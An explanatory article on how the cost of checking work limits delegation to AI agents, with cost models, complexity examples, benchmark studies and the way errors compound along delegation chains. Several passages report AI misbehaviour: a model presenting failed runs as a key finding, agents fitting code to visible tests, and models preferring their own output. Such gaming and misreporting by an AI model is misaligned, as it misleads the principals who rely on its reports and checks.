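# The cost of verification as a limit on how far AI delegation can extend

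## What does it mean for checking to limit delegation?

Delegation means handing a task to someone else while staying answerable for the result. Managers delegate to employees, firms to contractors, and people now delegate to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents also delegate to one another. Whoever delegates a task avoids doing it but then has to check that the result is right. Checking takes money, computing power or time, and this may limit how far delegation can go, however cheap the agents become.

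Suppose a person asks an agent for a report on heat-pump sales in France, Poland and Japan. The agent assigns each country to a different agent and assembles the sections they send back. The person is a *principal*, the party that hands over a task and answers for the result. The first agent is a *delegate*, the agent that receives a task, and it also becomes a principal when it hands out the country sections. A series of hand-overs, such as from the person to the first agent to the agent working on Poland, is a *delegation chain*. When a delegate splits its task among several others, the chain becomes a tree. *Depth* is the number of hand-overs between the top principal and the agent that does the work, which is two here. *Fan-out* is the number of delegates to which one agent directly hands work, which is three for the first agent.

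Checking the report requires a *specification*, a statement of what the work must satisfy. Here, the report must give unit sales for 2025, by manufacturer, with a source for every figure. If the person forgets to write "2025", a report full of 2023 figures will pass. The specification is therefore part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a check to be reliable. *Verification cost* is the compute, money and human time spent establishing that delegated work is acceptable.

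Suppose the person has one hour for checking, and comparing a country section with its sources takes 20 minutes. The person can check three sections. A fourth would have to go in unchecked, even if the agents were faster or computing were cheaper. The person's time is the *binding constraint*, the only resource whose increase would allow more delegation.

The attention of the person at the top is one limit on delegation. Another is the total cost of checking across the whole tree. The first agent could pay other agents to redo every sum, which would spare the person some reading, but at some point the checks would cost more than the report is worth. A third limit is the tolerance for undetected error, which is high for a background memo and very low for a share prospectus.

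Measuring that last budget requires three rates. Suppose the agents hand in 100 figures and 20 are wrong. The *fault rate* is then 20%. If a check rejects 15 of those 20, its *catch rate* is 75%. If it rejects no correct figures, it accepts 85, of which five are wrong. The *escape rate*, the share of accepted work that is faulty, is therefore about 6%.

### The rule for a single hand-over

For one task and one delegate, the decision comes down to a comparison. Delegate only if

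execution + checking + expected loss from missed errors < cost of doing the work oneself.

Suppose a country section would take the person 180 minutes by hand. The agent's fee is worth 5 minutes of the person's time, and checking takes 20. One section in five comes back wrong, the check catches three-quarters of those, and each wrong section it misses causes 600 minutes of trouble later. The expected loss from missed errors is 0.2 × 0.25 × 600, or 30 minutes, which brings the total for delegating to 55 minutes. Delegating with a check is better than working by hand until a missed error causes more than 3,100 minutes of trouble, about 52 hours. Delegating without a check is also better than working by hand, but it takes 125 minutes in total, compared with 55 with the check.

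This version leaves out two things. Someone has to redo the sections that the check rejects, and the person makes mistakes as well. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, build both into a model of one worker and one AI system. The worker chooses *d*, the probability of handing the task to the AI, and *s*, the effort that goes into checking. Write *H* for the cost of doing the task by hand, *A* for the AI's cost, *V(s)* for the cost of checking, *q* for the AI's chance of success and *φ(s)* for the catch rate that the effort buys. The expected cost is then

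cost = (1 − *d*) × *H* + *d* × [*A* + *V(s)* + (1 − *q*) × *φ(s)* × *H*].

The last term is the redoing: the AI fails, the worker notices, and the worker does the task by hand after all. If the worker's own success rate is *p*, a delegated task ends well with probability *q* + (1 − *q*) × *φ(s)* × *p*. Let *L* be the stake, the gain from success plus the loss from failure. The worker should delegate when

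*A* + *V(s)* + (1 − *q*) × *φ(s)* × *H* + *L* × (chance that delegated work ends up wrong) ≤ *H* + *L* × (1 − *p*),

which is the one-step rule with the missing pieces put back.

Cost and success both change in proportion to *d*, the amount of work delegated, so if delegating a little helps a worker, delegating everything helps most. The best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in circumstances can switch it from one to the other. Workers fall into one of three regimes: manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation.

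The paper's worked example shows how abrupt the switch from manual work to delegation is. The stake is 14, the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time. Delegating without a check lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, a loss worth 1.4. Unchecked delegation therefore beats manual work whenever *H* exceeds 1.4. A quicker worker, with an *H* of 1, does everything by hand until checking ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches about 0.35. Just past that point, the worker delegates everything, spends 0.75 on checking and catches 35% of the AI's errors. Success falls from 75% to 74.1%, and cost falls from 1 to 0.87. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is more gradual, because the best checking effort starts at zero and grows with ability. If a light check catches almost nothing, that change is abrupt too.

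The slip in success matters because the employer has more at stake than the worker and bears only part of the burden of the worker's effort. In the example, the switch at *H* = 1 leaves the employer slightly worse off, though the worker has acted sensibly. A better AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes worthwhile for the worker from *H* = 0.7 upwards. A worker with *H* = 1 who cannot check at all then delegates everything, and success falls from 75% to 70%. When Huang and colleagues cap the time or attention available, some workers no longer have enough to do the task by hand, and those who check badly also switch to unchecked delegation.

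The paper fits its model to one clinician and 38 diagnostic cases. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 39.5%, taking about two-thirds as long as without it. The fit implies a catch rate of 9%, from checking that took 62% as long as an unaided diagnosis. Checking would then take a lot of time and catch very little, but the catch rate rests on a single case, as the clinician with the AI's output got 15 right and the AI alone got 14. Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as an illustration. Their model is also static and includes only one hand-over.

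### Cheap execution and scarce human time

A much larger claim comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*: human capacity to verify, and no longer intelligence, is the binding constraint on growth for the economy as a whole. Their argument sets two costs side by side for every kind of task. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, so it falls as computing grows. The cost to verify is

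wage of the checker × feedback time ÷ checker's experience.

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether work was done well, from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage, and they can afford to check it when verifying it costs less than a verification budget. These two thresholds divide work into four zones.

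| | Checking is affordable | Checking is unaffordable |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Protein folding and mathematical proofs are the paper's examples of work that is easy to check. Corporate strategy is a dangerous example of work that is hard to check, because an agent can meet its quarterly targets long before anyone learns whether the strategy was sound.

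The paper's "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. This gap can be a misleading measure of danger. If agents can do 60% of tasks and people can check 60%, the gap is zero. But if people can check only half of the tasks that agents can do, 30% of all tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where agents can do the work affordably but people can't check it affordably. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the size of that zone as what drives the risk.

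In their model, Catalini and colleagues assume both cost formulas, the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power. They then prove that the automatable share rises towards 100% as computing power grows, while the share that is both automatable and checked can never exceed what people can check. The proof is short because computing power appears in only one of the two formulas. The widening gap is therefore close to a restatement of the premise that checking takes human time. In an extension, they let computers do the checking, so its cost falls too. The danger still persists because they assume that AI checkers share the blind spots of the systems they check.

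Counting feedback time as a cost is also debatable, because an investment may take ten years to show results, but reviewing the proposal takes far less time. The defence is that whoever approves the proposal stays liable for those ten years, which is reasonable if a reviewer signs for the outcome but an overstatement otherwise.

In the model, automation can also reduce the supply of experienced checkers. The model assumes that people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice, that experience fades at a constant rate, and that automation takes routine work away. If routine work halves and no extra practice replaces it, the long-run stock of experience falls, by half if there was no deliberate practice to begin with and by less otherwise. In the first case, the longest feedback time that people can afford to check at the same wage and budget also halves. But more expertise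 doesn't necessarily make checking cheaper, because each check by a better expert costs more if experts' pay rises faster than their experience.

The three budgets in the heat-pump report correspond here to human time, the verification budget, and a "risk budget" that caps the flow of unverified and misaligned output. Under that cap, a firm that halves the unverified share may deploy twice as much agent work.

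### Checking along a chain

Neither model contains an agent that delegates to another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, covers that case. It contains no experiments, so it is best read as an account of what a working system would need.

This framework distinguishes tasks by their *verifiability*, meaning how difficult and costly it is to validate the outcome. An untrusted delegate can handle a formal proof or code with good tests, but open-ended research needs a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. The framework proposes "contract-first decomposition," in which a principal may delegate a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify that way, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available method of checking,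 such as a unit test or a formal proof.

The rule works well for part of the heat-pump report. There is no test for whether Poland is an attractive market, but sales figures, subsidy rules and retail prices can each be checked. Drawing a conclusion from them still takes judgement, however finely the task is split. That conclusion can be wrong even if every piece passes its own check.

Splitting a task also adds overhead. Tomašev and colleagues count negotiation, contracts, verification and the principal's own reasoning as delegation overhead, and they infer that tasks below some level of complexity are not worth delegating. Suppose the overhead is 10 minutes per hand-over. Splitting a 180-minute section into 30 six-minute pieces then adds 300 minutes, more than the work itself takes. Some tasks that are too big to check whole will therefore not be worth delegating in parts either.

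When agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the work to C, verification and liability become recursive. A has no contract with C and often can't see what C does. B therefore checks C's work, signs a statement that it has done so, and sends A the statement along with its own result. A then has to check both B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. In the report example, this saves the person, who has little time, from reading three country sections against their sources. It also makes the person dependent on how reliably the first agent catches errors. A signature shows who vouched for the Polish figures, but the figures may still be wrong. To address this, the framework has a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which adds one more item to the trusted base.

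Liability follows the same route. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B responsible, and B seeks redress from C. Tomašev and colleagues do not expect the person at the top of a long chain to audit distant sub-delegates. They suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. Stopping uses some of the attention that delegation was meant to save. Accepting liability means little unless the agent, or a firm behind it, can pay. The framework has delegates post a deposit before they start, which they can lose if a dispute goes against them.

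## When is checking work cheaper than doing it?

In the heat-pump example, a country section takes 180 minutes to write by hand and 20 minutes to check. Delegation saves time because of that difference, which is far larger for some kinds of work. For example, a person without a better method can look for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 by dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed at the 24th, which is 89. Checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes one multiplication.

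The gap between factoring a number and checking the factors widens as the numbers grow. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model in September 2026 to help factor a 270-digit number, which required coordinating a lot of computing capacity. If the two factors have 135 digits each, multiplying them takes about 18,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a thousandth of a second.

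A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The definition puts no limit on how long finding a solution may take. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is in NP. Checking a completed 9 × 9 grid means looking for repeats in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, whereas completing it can take a lot of trial and error. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP, so that every problem that is quick to check is also quick to solve, is an open question.

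For a problem in NP, a quick check is guaranteed only when the answer is "yes" and comes with a solution that proves it. Suppose an agent plans a delivery route through 60 towns and hands in one of 480 km. Adding up the distances confirms that the route is within a 500 km limit. If the agent also claims that no shorter route exists, nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always prove this, and the principal may have to repeat the search. Delegated work often includes similar claims, such as that a contract has no other risky clauses or that a program has no more bugs.

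Until October 2026, many theorists also assumed that solving some problems takes exponentially longer than checking a solution. In the problem 3-SAT, there are *n* switches and a list of rules, each of which names settings for three switches and requires at least one of them. Checking a proposed setting of all the switches takes one pass through the list, while trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October, and Lance Fortnow discussed the result two days later in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog *Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026).

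According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time scales roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). With a million switches, that divides the exponent by about four, ignoring the algorithm's enormous overhead. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. For anyone delegating a search today, finding a solution is as hard as it was before. That could change, since nobody has proved that these problems have to be hard. In late November, Newsroom America reported unconfirmed rumours that an AI lab had found a much faster way to factor numbers.

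### Checking a matrix product with coin tosses

Matrix multiplication has a much narrower gap between doing and checking. Suppose a delegate receives two matrices *A* and *B*, each a grid of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns, and returns a third, *C*, as their product. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check *C* without recomputing it:

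1. Toss a coin *n* times to get a vector *r* whose entries are all 0 or 1.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, and then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept *C* if the two answers agree.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes about *n*² operations, and a round does this three times, so it takes about 3*n*² operations. It saves work by never multiplying *A* by *B*.

A small example shows how the check can miss an error. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the delegate returns 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), the first calculation gives (22, 50) and the second gives (22, 51), so the check rejects the product. It also rejects it with *r* = (1, 1), so two of the four possible vectors catch the error. The other two, (1, 0) and (0, 0), miss it because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

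A wrong product passes a round with probability at most 1/2, whatever the error and whatever the size of the matrix. If *C* is wrong, the difference between *AB* and *C* has a non-zero entry, in row *i* and column *j*, say. With every other coin toss fixed, changing the *j*th toss from 0 to 1 changes the *i*th entry of the final comparison by a non-zero amount, so the comparison can come out equal for at most one of the two values. A wrong product therefore passes ten independent rounds with probability at most 1/1,024, or under 0.1%. A correct product always passes. If a fifth of the products are wrong, at most about one in 4,000 of those that pass ten rounds will be wrong.

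This holds even if the delegate tries to cheat, as long as the checker tosses the coins after the delegate hands in *C*. A delegate who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of *C*. The arithmetic also has to be exact, because ordinary rounding errors would make some correct products fail the check.

How much the check saves depends on how cheaply the delegate can multiply. Volker Strassen brought the cost down to about *n*^2.81 in 1969, and many researchers expected that better methods would eventually get arbitrarily close to *n*². In November 2026, however, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, together with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. At that exponent checking keeps an advantage over doing, but asymptotically it is a factor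 of only about *n*^0.25. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio of the cost of multiplying to *n*² is:

| Size *n* | Schoolbook method | Strassen's method | Best possible exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 270 | about 6 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 1,700 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 72,000 | about 32 |

The constants matter when the ratio is this small. Ten rounds of checking take about 30*n*² operations. If someone had a method that multiplied the matrices in exactly *n*^2.25 operations, ten rounds would take three times as many operations as the multiplication at *n* = 10,000, and checking would take fewer only when *n* passed 810,000. No such method is in use. Maier notes that the result concerns asymptotic operation counts and would not change practical computing. At *n* = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes more than 300 times as many operations as ten rounds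 of checking. Still, a check that takes less computation than the work today can lose that advantage if somebody finds a faster way to do the work.

### Why AI improves fastest on work that is easy to check

Most work has no theorem about how hard it is to check. In the July 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts everyday tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. A question whose answer takes a search through 100 websites to find is also much easier to check, because a single page may confirm the answer. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write, and a scientific hypothesis that takes a moment to propose may take years to test.

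Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reason lies in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts and a grader scores them, so that training can reinforce whatever earned a high score. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

- there is an objective truth about which solutions are good;
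- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check correlates closely with real quality;
- the score can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

A competition mathematics problem with a known answer has most of these properties, while a corporate strategy has hardly any. "Proportional" is loose, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity, and the law covers only tasks that can be solved. It still suggests an awkward pattern for delegation, in which fault rates fall fastest on work where catch rates are already high, and agents stay least reliable where their principals have the most trouble noticing faults.

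Training and delegation also require different kinds of checks. A model in training may need millions of scores, so a check that takes a day is too slow, but a principal who wants one bridge design can easily wait a day. A check that is right on average may be good enough for training, whereas a principal is left with the particular design that passed, even if the check was wrong about it.

How hard it is to check work depends on what counts as checking, as one of Wei's own examples, the code for a website like Instagram, shows. A team may need years to build the site, and anyone can click around it for a few minutes to see whether it works. But that won't reveal whether strangers can read private messages or whether the site can handle a hundred million users.

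### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually handle this by writing tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. Tests take little effort to run and fit Wei's list well. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice checked how often people would accept code that passes tests. In 2025, its staff reviewed one model's work on 18 fairly large programming tasks. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the passing code was ready to use without changes.

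The second comparison was larger and used better-placed judges. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written to fix 95 real issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes automatically.

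Maintainers are inconsistent too. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore scaled its results, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would count as reaching half the human level. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, so the tests have an escape rate of about 50% by the maintainers' standard.

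Some of these rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which a principal in a hurry might forgive. Others were for code that broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the issue. Even when METR counted every change judged more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the sample was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and METR doesn't treat it as a limit on what agents can do. The difference between the two checks still applies to newer models. The tests covered behaviour on chosen inputs, while the maintainers also considered whether they wanted to keep and maintain the code.

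Tests can also reject good work. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers found valid fixes among the rejected changes for only one of 27 issues, but people had already screened that benchmark for unfair tests. The problem is bigger elsewhere. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a review of coding benchmarks, explains that programmers write the tests attached to a change to validate that particular change, so the tests may reject a different fix that is equally good.

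### Epoch AI's own work

Research is harder to check than code, because no test suite can establish whether a finding is important or a chart is clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried to measure how well models do such work by giving them some of its own. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric of what Epoch would require of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

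The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

One mistake shows why such work is hard to check. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set too low a limit on how much text they could use, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only the write-up would have seen a plausible result. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to examine the runs and ask why so many were empty, which is much of the work of doing the analysis.

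Epoch published another round in November, again with six models and grading by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

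This is one employer with few tasks, and its standards may be higher than most. But an average of 82% saves a reviewer less work than it seems to, because the missing 18% could be anywhere and somebody has to check the whole piece, just as they would at 65%. The saving comes when results on a task get so close to 100% that a reviewer can stop checking. That has happened once at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

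### Paying for the specification

The easy checks all start from a short, complete statement of what counts as right. For factoring, the two numbers must be greater than 1 and multiply to the number given. For the matrices, *C* must equal *AB*. Even very long work can have a short specification. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a machine-checkable proof of about 35,000 lines, of which a reader has to check only the 13-line statement.

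Most work arrives without such a statement, so somebody has to write one. Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check, such as working out the answer to a competition problem beforehand or writing a thorough set of tests. The time this takes counts as part of delegating. Delegating a country section saves 125 minutes, so a specification that takes longer than that to write wipes out the saving, unless it can be reused. If a set of tests takes eight hours to write and replaces 20 minutes of reading each time, it recovers the time spent on it after 24 pieces of work. Routine jobs can easily reach that number, unlike a one-off research question.

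Writing the specification also takes judgement about what matters. The programmer Alperen Keles observes that tests contain only the facts somebody chose to write down, and that two people would choose different ones for the same system. Repeating a check doesn't make up for anything the specification leaves out. Ten rounds of Freivalds' method, for example, give strong assurance that a matrix product is correct, but they can't detect that the wrong matrices were multiplied.

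Casting out nines, an old way to check sums by hand, has a similar weakness. It compares digit sums and catches about eight in nine random errors. But it never catches two swapped digits, because swapping them leaves the digit sum unchanged, so a clerk whose only errors are swaps will pass every time. Fixed software tests also have gaps, and an agent that can see the tests may fit its work to them. In the extreme case, a program that only stores the expected answers to ten tests will pass all ten. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards passing the tests rewards every way of passing them, including ways the test writer would have ruled out.

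When work is easy to check, it is tempting to delegate jobs that are probably too hard for the agent. In *Agentics*, Clifford, a co-founder of a company that sells agent software, compares this to playing a slot machine, since an hour of an agent's time looks worth spending on a job that might take a skilled programmer weeks, even if success is unlikely. But the same check gives much weaker assurance on harder jobs. The check on the heat-pump figures, which catches three-quarters of the errors, had an escape rate of about 6% when 20% of attempts were faulty. If a harder job raises the fault rate to 80%, the same check accepts 20 correct attempts and 20 faulty ones out of every 100.

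Clifford uses the term "verification debt" for the problems that build up afterwards. Features that nobody has properly checked become part of the system, later agents copy their bad patterns, and each new change gets harder to review. Clifford's remedy is to use some of the cheap labour to improve the checks. While building one tool, Clifford had an agent write the rules the program must never break and set up nightly runs that test it with random inputs. This took about two extra hours.

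## How do errors and checking costs grow with each level of delegation?

Suppose the heat-pump report grows from three countries to 125 regional markets. The person delegates to five agents, who each delegate to five more, who each delegate to another five. The 125 agents at the last level write the sections. Checking one section still takes 20 minutes, and writing it by hand still takes 180. Whether delegation saves time now also depends on who checks what.

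Write *b* for the fan-out, *d* for the depth and *v* for the cost of one check. The tree has *b* agents at depth one, *b*² at depth two and *b*^*d* at the bottom. The bottom agents write sections, the agents above them assemble what comes back, and every agent hands one piece of work to its principal. The number of pieces is

*N* = *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = *b*(*b*^*d* − 1) / (*b* − 1).

With a fan-out of 5 and a depth of 3, that makes 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 pieces.

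### Who checks what

Under *central checking*, the person at the top checks every piece, which takes *N* × *v*. The load grows roughly as *b*^*d*, or about fivefold with each level here. At depth one the person spends 100 minutes, and at depth three about 52 hours. A single AI checker would have a bigger budget, but the load would grow at the same rate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a central agent also has a limited *span of control*, the number of subordinates one manager can oversee, because its computing power and response time are limited.

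Under *link-by-link checking*, each agent checks only its direct delegates. The tree still needs 155 checks, but nobody makes more than five of them, and the person spends 100 minutes at any depth. The total is also close to a fixed share of the work. If *H* is the cost of writing one section by hand, checking costs at most

(*v* / *H*) × *b* / (*b* − 1)

of what it would cost to write all the sections by hand. In the example that is 11.1% at depth one and 13.8% at depth three, and it never passes 13.9%. Economists reached a similar result for firms long ago. According to Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, Martin Beckmann showed in 1960 that if managers' wages are the only cost of administration, that cost grows roughly in line with the number of workers. Beckmann concluded that it can't limit the size of a firm.

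Under *repeated checking*, every level re-checks everything below it. Three different principals check a section at depth three, so the checking time per section grows in proportion to *d*. The total time is *v* × (*b* + 2*b*² + … + *d* × *b*^*d*), which comes to 143 hours for 430 checks. With these figures, checking takes longer than writing every section by hand once the depth reaches eight.

| Depth, with fan-out 5 | Central: person / whole tree | Link by link: person / whole tree | Repeated: person / whole tree |
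|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 2 | 30 / 30 | 5 / 30 | 30 / 55 |
| 3 | 155 / 155 | 5 / 155 | 155 / 430 |
| 4 | 780 / 780 | 5 / 780 | 780 / 2,930 |

The person's checking load grows with the depth of delegation under central and repeated checking, but not under link-by-link checking. The checking cost per section grows with depth only under repeated checking.

Link-by-link checking takes little work per finished section only when agents split the work. If each agent passes the whole job to a single delegate, the fan-out is 1 and the tree is a line, so ten hand-overs need ten checks for one finished section.

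Checking also stays quick only if *v* is the same at every level, which is a strong assumption. Each of the five pieces that reach the person covers 25 sections. Reading all 25 would take 500 minutes, and the person would be back to repeated checking. To keep the check to 20 minutes, the agent has to send a summary. The person can't find errors in material the summary leaves out, and so relies on other agents' checks.

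### The chance that every piece is right

How far the person can rely on those checks depends on the escape rate. Let *e* be the fault rate, *r* the catch rate and *f* the false-rejection rate, which is the share of sound pieces that the check rejects. A piece is faulty and gets through with probability *e*(1 − *r*). It is sound and gets through with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). Dividing the first probability by the sum of the two gives the escape rate:

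*q* = *e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)].

If errors are independent, *n* accepted pieces are all sound with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 10% of pieces are faulty and the check catches 90% of those without rejecting any sound ones, the escape rate, meaning the share of accepted pieces that are faulty, is 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%. The chance that all accepted pieces are sound is then 95.7% for four pieces and 94.6% for five. A person who accepts at most a 5% chance of any undetected error can therefore allow four hand-overs in a line where each delegate does one piece of the work and passes on the rest, or 46 if the check catches 99% of faulty pieces.

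| Catch rate | Escape rate | Pieces allowed (hand-overs in a line) | Depth allowed with fan-out 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 4 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.11% | 46 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 461 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 0.0011% | 4,616 | 5 |

Trees use up the allowance in far fewer levels than lines do. With a fan-out of 5, a tree two levels deep has 30 pieces, which is within the limit of 46, but a third level brings the total to 155. Cutting the escape rate tenfold makes the longest acceptable line ten times longer but adds only about 1.4 levels to the tree. The check on the heat-pump figures has an escape rate of about 6%, so even a single piece exceeds the allowance.

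False rejections matter less than missed errors, as long as they are infrequent. If the check with a 90% catch rate also rejects 10% of sound pieces, the escape rate rises only from 1.1% to 1.2%, and the main effect is that good work gets redone. But a high catch rate alone doesn't show that a check works. A checker that rejects nine pieces in ten at random has a catch rate of 90%, yet the work it accepts has, on average, the same error rate as the work it received.

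### Errors that come together

Real errors often have a common cause. If all the agents take their figures from the same inaccurate database, their sections will tend to be wrong together. In the extreme case, the accepted pieces are either all sound or all faulty. With the 90% check, the chance that they are all sound is then 98.9%, however many there are. Assuming independent errors is therefore cautious when setting a limit on the chance of any error, but not when estimating the damage, because the whole report is wrong in the remaining 1.1% of cases.

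Things are worse when checkers share blind spots. Repeated checking costs more than link-by-link checking, and what it offers in return is a second chance to catch each fault. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of faults should both miss only 1%, which would raise the number of pieces allowed from 4 to 46. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers miss faults at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

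*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

In one example, the first checker has an error rate of 10% and the second has an error rate of 5%. Both are wrong at the same time in 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and in up to 5% of cases if they are not. At 5%, using both checkers is no better than using the more accurate one alone.

AI judges' errors can be highly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two checkers that each catch 90% of faults were correlated to that degree, both would miss 6% of faults. Adding the second checker would then raise the number of pieces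 allowed from 4 to 7, whereas an independent one would raise it to 46. The 0.56 figure is only a rough guide, because choosing the better of two responses differs from finding a fault in a report. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation among more accurate models.

The limits loosen if a single error does no harm. Suppose comparison with the national total always exposes one wrong regional figure, so harm occurs only when two pieces are wrong. The check with a 90% catch rate then allows 32 pieces instead of 4, enough for depth two. This depends heavily on the errors being independent, since a shared cause makes two errors almost as likely as one. Some faults also arise only when pieces are combined. If one section counts appliances sold and another counts appliances installed, both may be correct, but only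 the agent that assembles them can notice that adding their totals gives a meaningless figure.

Later agents may also repair earlier errors. The usual formula for a chain of *d* unchecked agents gives the chance of a wrong result as 1 − (1 − *V*)^*d*, where *V* is each agent's chance of error. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies agents under attack, treats this as a coarse upper bound because it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran chains of three models in which each later model revised the earlier answers. A score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The later models may have cut or softened claims, including some true ones. Every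 model in these chains also saw the original request, which a delegate further down a tree often doesn't see.

### Instructions change on the way down

So far, each check has compared the work with the right specification. But the person gives a specification only to the first agents, which write new ones for their own delegates. Suppose the person asks for heat-pump sales and the first agent asks its delegates for sales of air-source heat pumps, which leaves out ground-source ones. The delegates return correct figures for what they were asked, and the first agent accepts them because they match the specification it wrote, so a better catch rate at that level wouldn't help.

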